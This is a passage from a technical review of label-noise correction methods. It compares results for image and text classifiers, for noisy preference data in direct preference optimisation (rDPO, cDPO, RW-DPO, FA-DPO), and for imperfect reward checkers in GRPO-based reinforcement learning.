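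They attribute the larger gains in accuracy to noise that changes the most probable class. That cannot explain a gain under symmetric noise below the threshold, just as it cannot explain the early lead in their long training runs. The finite sample might explain the gain, and so might the classifier's limited capacity. A linear classifier for ten classes, trained on the 512 features of an 18-layer residual network, has about 5,000 parameters for 50,000 images. It cannot match the noisy posterior on every input, so it may need correction even with unlimited data. They designed the experiment to approximate unlimited data by preventing memorisation, so it provides little evidence about high-capacity networks trained from the start on noisy labels.

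The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Under artificial symmetric noise, Zhu and colleagues' uncorrected classifier on DINOv2 features lost 0.1 points of accuracy at a noise rate of 50%, 3.8 points at 80% and 22 points at 85%. Correction can therefore add almost no accuracy until the noise becomes extreme, which is also where Feng and colleagues saw the clearest gains. At 85% noise, the 50,000 labels are equivalent to only about 150 clean ones by the measure of signal strength, so even a perfect method would have little information to learn from.

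The studies would differ in calibration, which Zhu and colleagues did not report. With 40% symmetric noise, their classifier was 99.1% accurate. If it also fitted the noisy labels well, its confidence would have been about 60%, a calibration error of almost 40 points that does not appear in the accuracy figures. Their conclusion that label noise can be ignored holds for a user who needs only the top class.

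Accuracy also has more room to improve when the noise depends on the image. When Zhu and colleagues generated such noise at a rate of 50%, the same linear classifier's accuracy fell to 74.7%, against 99.1% under symmetric noise at the same rate. They compared it with a method that estimates a separate matrix for parts of an image, which scored 54.0%. But that method was also 20 points behind when only 10% of the labels were wrong, so much of the difference must come from the features, and the comparison doesn't show how much correction would help a classifier trained on those features.

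### Correction combined with pretraining and Mixup

Feng and colleagues then combined forward correction with pretraining and Mixup in two ways. Their FEC (feature-enhanced correction) keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only the linear classifier. JEC (joint-enhanced correction) trains both. The Mixup figures below are Li and colleagues' best-epoch results:

| Data and noise | Mixup alone | FEC | JEC | DivideMix |
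|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 95.6% | 88.1% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 87.1% | 87.3% | 88.8% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 71.6% | 85.6% | 78.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% symmetric | 52.2% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 57.3% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% symmetric | 14.6% | 44.1% | 16.2% | 31.5% |

(The noise rates are those of Li and colleagues, who redrew the chosen labels from all the classes, including the right one. A rate of 90% thus makes 81% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong. Feng and colleagues describe flips to the other classes only, but with ten classes a 90% rate of such flips would leave no information in the labels, and an accuracy of 82.5% would be impossible.)

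DivideMix, Li and colleagues' own method, does not use T. It trains two networks, and each sorts the training set for the other by fitting two bell curves to the losses of the examples. Examples with a high loss probably have wrong labels, so the method discards those labels but keeps the images as unlabelled data. DivideMix beats both of Feng and colleagues' combined methods in seven of their nine CIFAR settings, often by a wide margin, although they call their methods fully competitive with such sample selection. FEC wins the two settings with 90% noise. On Clothing1M, DivideMix reaches 74.8% accuracy and JEC 72.2%. FEC, whose fixed features protect the classifier from noise only if they suit the task, reaches 61.9%, 7 points below uncorrected training.

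The table does not show how much correction contributes to either method, because it has no row for pretraining and Mixup without correction. JEC's lead over Mixup combines the effects of correction and pretraining. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that FEC's stability at high noise comes mostly from its fixed features rather than correction. They trained an uncorrected linear classifier on features from a 50-layer network that had learned from CIFAR-10 images without labels. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 91.7% with 20% of the labels wrong to 89.1% with 80% wrong. FEC's fell from 88.1% to 82.5% over a similar range.

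Zhang and colleagues instead isolated the effect of Mixup by adding it to forward correction with the true T and early stopping. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.9 points with 50% symmetric noise, 1.7 points with 80% symmetric noise and 0.8 points with 40% asymmetric noise. These gains are much smaller than the gap between Mixup and uncorrected training in Li and colleagues' results, which is 7.7 points at 50% noise even at the best epoch. Mixup may provide some of the same benefit as corrected training with early stopping, but the two papers' baselines differ too much to be sure.

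Only four sets of results therefore isolate the effect of correction: Patrini and colleagues' runs, Li and colleagues' results with and without forward correction, Toner and Storkey's experiments, and Feng and colleagues' linear classifiers on fixed features.

### Text classification

Patrini and colleagues' film-review experiments remain a useful test for text because T is known and the runs were repeated. With 10% symmetric noise, forward correction gained 0.7 points with word embeddings and lost 0.2 with the LSTM, for which the standard deviations were 0.5 without correction and 0.2 with it. With 10% of positive and 5% of negative reviews mislabelled, it gained 0.9 points with word embeddings and 0.2 with the LSTM. Correction thus helped little when networks were trained from scratch on mildly noisy reviews, but it gained 13 to 23 points at rates of 40% and 5%.

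Estimating T was also easier here than for images, which Patrini and colleagues suggest is because there are just two classes. With the estimated T, the LSTM lost only 0.5 points at the highest noise rate. Each label in the reviews is more common in its own class than in the other, a condition that the image experiments violated at 60% noise. On the original reviews without added noise, the estimated T raised the embedding network's accuracy from 86.7% to 87.0%. Patrini and colleagues take this as a sign that the method had found natural errors in the labels.

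Text classifiers now usually start from a language model, such as BERT, that has already learned from large amounts of unlabelled text. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such models benefit from methods that model, clean or filter noisy examples, using several types of noise. The methods did not always improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

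This resembles the result with DINOv2, where robust losses added little because the features were already good. But practitioners usually fine-tune BERT itself on the labelled examples, and that step lowered the image network's accuracy by more than 20 points under heavy noise. The finding also covers noise-handling methods as a group, so it does not show whether forward correction with a good T would help a pretrained text classifier, or improve calibration where accuracy stays the same.

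### Gains by type of noise and training

The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from forward correction over uncorrected training, in comparisons designed to vary only the correction. None of them varies the size of the training set, so they do not measure how much correction reduces the number of training examples needed.

| Noise | Training | Source | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
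| Symmetric, 10–20% | From scratch, true T | Patrini and colleagues | −0.2 to 1.9; CIFAR-100: 6.1 |
| Symmetric, 20–40% | From scratch, end of training | Toner and Storkey | 4.6 to 15.2 |
| Symmetric, 20–90% | From scratch, best epoch | Li and colleagues | −0.5 to 0.4 |
| Symmetric, 20–90% | From scratch, last epochs | Li and colleagues | −0.4 to 2.0 |
| Asymmetric, 10–20% | From scratch, true T | Patrini and colleagues | 0.2 to 1.3; CIFAR-100: 4.6 |
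| Asymmetric, 40%, CIFAR-10 | From scratch | Li and colleagues | 2.2 at best epoch, 10.8 at the end |
| Asymmetric, 40% and 5%, film reviews | From scratch, true T | Patrini and colleagues | 13.3 to 22.8 |
| Asymmetric, 60%, images | From scratch, true T | Patrini and colleagues | 26.9 to 51.3 |
| Sellers' errors, Clothing1M | Pretrained, T from clean labels | Patrini and colleagues | 0.9 |
| Artificial, CIFAR | Linear classifier on fixed features | Feng and colleagues | Clear at high noise, small at low noise; better calibration throughout |

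## Correcting for noisy preferences and rewards in language models

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on judgements of its answers. These judgements contain errors, as class labels do. But the model has to learn how much better one answer is than another, and noise distorts that difference even when it doesn't change their order.

### What direct preference optimisation fits

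Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs. Each example has a prompt, two answers A and B, and a record of which answer an annotator preferred. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as a reference. DPO compares the probabilities π that the trained model gives the two answers with the reference's probabilities π_ref, and combines them into a margin:

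d = β × [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

It treats d as the log-odds that an annotator prefers A, so the probability of that preference is 1/(1 + e^−d). The loss is two-class cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when d equals the log-odds of the recorded preferences. The trained model's odds of producing A rather than B are then the reference's odds multiplied by the odds of the recorded preferences raised to the power 1/β.

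Suppose annotators prefer A 90% of the time, the reference model produces B four times as often as A, and β is 1. The preference odds are 9 to 1, so the trained model produces A 9/4, or 2.25, times as often as B. If random errors reverse 30% of the records, A wins only 66% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and the odds fall to 1.94 to 1. The trained model then produces B about twice as often as A. The noise has changed which answer the model gives more often, even though A remains the more common label and the problem is therefore immune in the earlier sense.

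Patrini and colleagues' claim that correction is unnecessary in principle therefore does not carry over to DPO, even for symmetric noise and unlimited data. DPO, like calibration, requires the clean posterior itself. Lowering β does not correct this, because the noise shrinks strong preferences by a larger fraction than weak ones. When 30% of labels are flipped, a nearly even preference keeps 40% of its log-odds, a 90% preference keeps 30%, and a 98% preference keeps about 20%.

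### Three losses for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply backward correction to this problem. Let ε be the flip rate, ℓ_rec the DPO loss for the recorded preference and ℓ_rev the loss for the opposite one. Their robust DPO, or rDPO, minimises

((1 − ε) × ℓ_rec − ε × ℓ_rev)/(1 − 2ε)

This is Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss for two classes with both flip rates equal to ε, so averaging it over the random flips gives the clean DPO loss.

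Forward correction uses the exact likelihood of the noisy preference label. If the model assigns probability p to the recorded preference and labels are flipped with probability ε, the loss is −ln[(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)].

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, minimises (1 − ε) × ℓ_rec + ε × ℓ_rev. This is an upper bound on the exact loss, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, but minimising it can give a different solution. cDPO mixes each record with its opposite, which amounts to adding the noise a second time. In the example, its target for A is 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3 = 0.56, which is further from the true 0.90 than plain DPO's target of 0.66.

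The table shows how each loss pushes the margin when the model has already reached the correct probability of 0.90 and the flip rate is 30%:

| Loss | Record says A | Record says B | Average push | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | up 0.10 | down 0.90 | down 0.24 | 0.66 |
| cDPO | down 0.20 | down 0.60 | down 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Exact likelihood | up 0.05 | down 0.11 | 0 | 0.90 |
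| rDPO | up 0.85 | down 1.65 | 0 | 0.90 |

Chowdhury and colleagues call the exact likelihood biased too, because its average differs from the clean loss. Its value is biased in that sense, but the table shows that its minimum is in the right place. The two corrections differ mainly in how heavily they weight each record's gradient. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), here 0.75, to the weight of every record, however well the model already fits it. The added gradients cancel only across many similar pairs, so rDPO has the same weakness on finite data as backward correction.

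The paper's theory covers policies that are log-linear in fixed features, trained on data that cover those features well. In this setting, rDPO on noisy data needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data, the same multiple as for two-class labels. This does not show that rDPO needs fewer noisy comparisons than plain DPO, because the baseline is DPO on clean data.

### Results with randomly flipped preferences

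Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which had flipped labels. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences and scored the results. After 1,000 steps, rDPO had a mean score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels, while DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88 and cDPO scored 0.83. The conservative loss did help when they trained a separate reward model and then optimised against it. Plain training scored 0.78, the conservative version 0.87 and the robust version 0.94. This task favours aggressive methods because there is almost no penalty for making a review too positive.

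Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a harder test. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, compared the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model that DPO had trained on the unflipped labels for the same two epochs. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. The figures are averages over three runs, and rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate:

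| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

cDPO did worse than no correction at every flip rate, as one would expect from a loss that adds the noise twice. rDPO recovered 3.5 of the 4.1 points that DPO lost at 10% flips, but only 5.5 of 15.5 at 30%. With unlimited data it would recover everything. At 30% flips, however, the comparisons are worth only about 3,200 clean ones by the measure of signal strength. The gain from rDPO is also not a pure finite-sample effect, because the shrunken margins of plain DPO would persist in a larger data set.

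Luo and colleagues did not run the exact likelihood on the language model, but they included it in simulations of a linear preference model whose true weights they knew. The direction of the weights determines which answer in a pair the model prefers. Under random flips, the average error in direction was 0.383 for both DPO and rDPO and 0.374 for the exact likelihood. The relative error, which also reflects the length of the weight vector and so the strength of the preferences, was 0.632 for DPO, 0.406 for rDPO and 0.385 for the exact likelihood. Correction mostly improved the estimated strength of the preferences and barely changed how accurately the model ordered the answers.

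### A reliability weight for every comparison

The last row of the table is the paper's own method, RW-DPO, which gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. It models the probability of the recorded preference as w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p), which is forward correction with a separate flip rate of 1 − w for each pair. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 means the pair has no effect on training, and 0 reverses the preference.

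RW-DPO penalizes lowering a comparison's weight, because freely chosen weights could accommodate any comparison. It first trains with DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and the model. A comparison keeps a weight of exactly 1 if the model agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly. In the language-model runs, the limit was 0.85 standard deviations of the margins, estimated in a way that resists outliers. If the model contradicts a comparison by two standard deviations, the first update lowers its weight to about 0.66. The penalty stops growing once a weight is small enough, so a comparison can be completely reversed, but with these settings the weights stayed above one half.

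Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such method can tell which records are wrong, even when the true margin d is known. A record that contradicts the usual preference may be a flip, or it may come from an annotator who really disagreed. If flipped and unflipped records are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). This is 10% for a pair on which annotators agree 90% of the time, and 27% when d is 1. Identifying every flip among n comparisons requires margins of about ln n. For the 19,852 comparisons in the experiment, annotators would have to favour the better answer by roughly 20,000 to 1 on every pair.

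In practice, RW-DPO lowered the weights of fewer than a third of the flipped records, and also of 11 to 13% of the correct ones. At most half of the records it down-weighted were flips. The high win rates are therefore puzzling, and two other results suggest that correcting flips is not their main cause. RW-DPO also beat clean-label DPO, by 52.8 to 47.2, when no labels had been flipped. PLC-DPO, a rival method by Cho and colleagues that blends each record with its opposite according to the margin, did equally well even though its corrections were no more likely than chance to fall on flipped pairs. Both methods may mainly limit how hard the model fits records that contradict it, which can help with natural label errors or simply act as regularisation. The win rates also relied on a single reward model as judge, and accuracy at identifying the preferred answer in clean pairs fell slightly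 with both methods.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (*When Human Preferences Flip*, 2025) therefore predict a flip rate for each pair, the probability that its label is reversed, and insert it into the exact likelihood. Their method, FA-DPO, computes this rate by logistic regression on the lengths of the two answers, the probabilities the model gives them and the size of the margin. It first trains the flip model early in fine-tuning, when the language model has learned general patterns but few individual errors. It then alternates between updating the two models. If the predicted flip rate exceeds 50%, the gradient changes sign, so the pair trains the language model to favor the answer labeled as worse.

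They tested it on UltraFeedback with artificial flips. Each cell gives the accuracy at picking the preferred answer in clean test pairs, followed by the win rate against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model and flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20% | 73.9 / 62.9 | 75.2 / 64.5 | 74.0 / 59.8 | 78.8 / 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0 / 56.1 | 65.7 / 56.1 | 64.0 / 55.9 | 78.9 / 68.5 |
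| Mistral-7B, 40% | 62.1 / 35.4 | 63.2 / 34.6 | 63.1 / 36.7 | 78.5 / 59.0 |

FA-DPO was as accurate with 40% of the labels flipped as with 20%, which is possible only because these flips were highly predictable. Xu and colleagues scored each pair with another logistic model on its features and flipped the label of every pair whose score passed a threshold. All the labels past the threshold were therefore wrong, and a flip model of the same form could learn to reverse them. At 40%, rDPO, which applies one flip rate to every pair, did slightly worse than DPO on Llama-3.1-8B and only about one point better on Mistral-7B. On the original labels, where any errors were natural, FA-DPO raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Pythia-1B, from 68.2% to 73.1% but left its win rate almost unchanged (66.9% against 67.0%).

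When each pair has only one recorded preference, the data cannot determine an arbitrary flip rate for each pair. The same problem arises with instance-dependent noise in class labels. FA-DPO avoids it by assuming a simple formula for the flip rate, and is guaranteed to recover the clean preferences only if the flip rates are accurate.

### Correcting the rewards of an imperfect checker

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the annotator. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more probable and the others less probable. Checkers can reject correct answers and accept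 wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that rejects 12/36 because the answer key says 1/3, and notes that a single token can fool a language model acting as judge.

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. Backward correction subtracts 0.1 from every reward and divides by 0.7, which restores the averages to 1 and 0. But El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) note in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that this has no effect on GRPO, because standardising a group's rewards cancels any shift or rescaling. They therefore also replace the standard deviation that GRPO divides by with an estimate of what it would be for clean rewards. The plain correction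 does have an effect in Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide.

They tested the Dr. GRPO version on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH), with random errors at known rates:

| Model and problems | False positives, false negatives | Clean rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
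| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The gains were 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming problems when real reward models served as checkers and error rates were estimated from problems with known answers.

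It is less clear what caused these gains. When one pair of error rates applies to all problems, subtracting the group mean cancels the correction's shift, so the correction only multiplies every reward difference by the same number, here 1/0.7. Dr. GRPO balances rewards against a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so reducing the penalty and adjusting the learning rate would have the same effect. As with DPO, training on noisy labels still favors right answers, but less strongly relative to the reference model. A run with clean rewards and a smaller penalty might therefore also have improved, which would explain how the corrected Llama-3.2-1B could beat clean rewards by 5 points. The main comparisons do not include uncorrected training with a retuned penalty.

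Cai and colleagues also derive a forward correction, which needs only the rate of false negatives. They report that both corrections beat uncorrected training on mathematics, and that models learn faster with the forward correction, which also stays stable under heavier noise.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found no such benefit when the reference answers were wrong. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong answers that the same model had produced, after removing the 16% of supposedly wrong answers that were right. With half of the reference answers wrong, they gave Cai and colleagues' forward correction the true noise rates. Neither it nor any of four other modified algorithms beat GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3 to 7 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

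They then corrected 372 of 600 human-written examples for translating questions into database queries. Training on the original examples instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points, and forward correction did not consistently help. On one model, it did significantly worse than ordinary training on the original examples.

The type of error can explain the disagreement. El Mansouri and colleagues' simulated checker errs independently on each answer, so most right answers to every problem still earn a reward. A wrong answer key rejects the right answer every time and rewards the same wrong one. An average error rate doesn't describe such a problem, and scaling up its rewards reinforces the wrong answer more strongly. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) raises another objection to transition matrices in this setting, that wrong answers form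 an open set without fixed classes.

### When uncorrected training tolerates noisy rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. With some probability they inverted all test results for a group of answers, redrawing the errors each time a problem came up. The model trained without noise scored 0.890 on 90 held-out problems. Uncorrected training stayed within one point of that score at up to 20% noise, lost two points at 30%, and deteriorated substantially from 40%. The interval for the difference at 20% was a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is possible.

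Inverting a group reverses its update, so noise at rate p multiplies the average update by 1 − 2p, apart from the effects of a formatting penalty that the noise did not change and the limits GRPO places on each step. Errors that affect answers separately also scramble the ranking within a group, and they did more damage. At 10% noise, the best scores were about 0.86 with these errors, compared with 0.89 when whole groups were inverted. The experiment did not include a run with correction, so it does not show whether correction would have recovered the losses at higher noise rates.

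Errors that are drawn anew each time training returns to a problem average out, much as ten noisy labels per image did for Feng and colleagues. An error in the answer key doesn't average out, because it is the same on every visit. The two studies' results are still close at low error rates, since Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong. Random mistakes in the key also seem fairly harmless while enough correct answers remain. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still worked well with 60% of the answers randomly altered, but with 90% altered it did worse than training on a single correct example.

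Tolerance of noisy rewards also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with each model's most frequent wrong answer. A Llama model's reward rose almost as fast on the corrupted mathematics problems as on clean ones, which suggests it was memorising the answers. Models that fitted their training problems quickly were generally less robust.

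More computation may not close the accuracy gap between models trained with noisy rewards and those trained with clean ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues analyse when checker errors slow learning and when they reverse it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning by training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with increasing numbers of answers per problem. The gap persisted. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory predicts a lasting gap when the penalty for moving away from the reference model is fixed, because training with weaker rewards then settles at a lower success rate, however long it runs.
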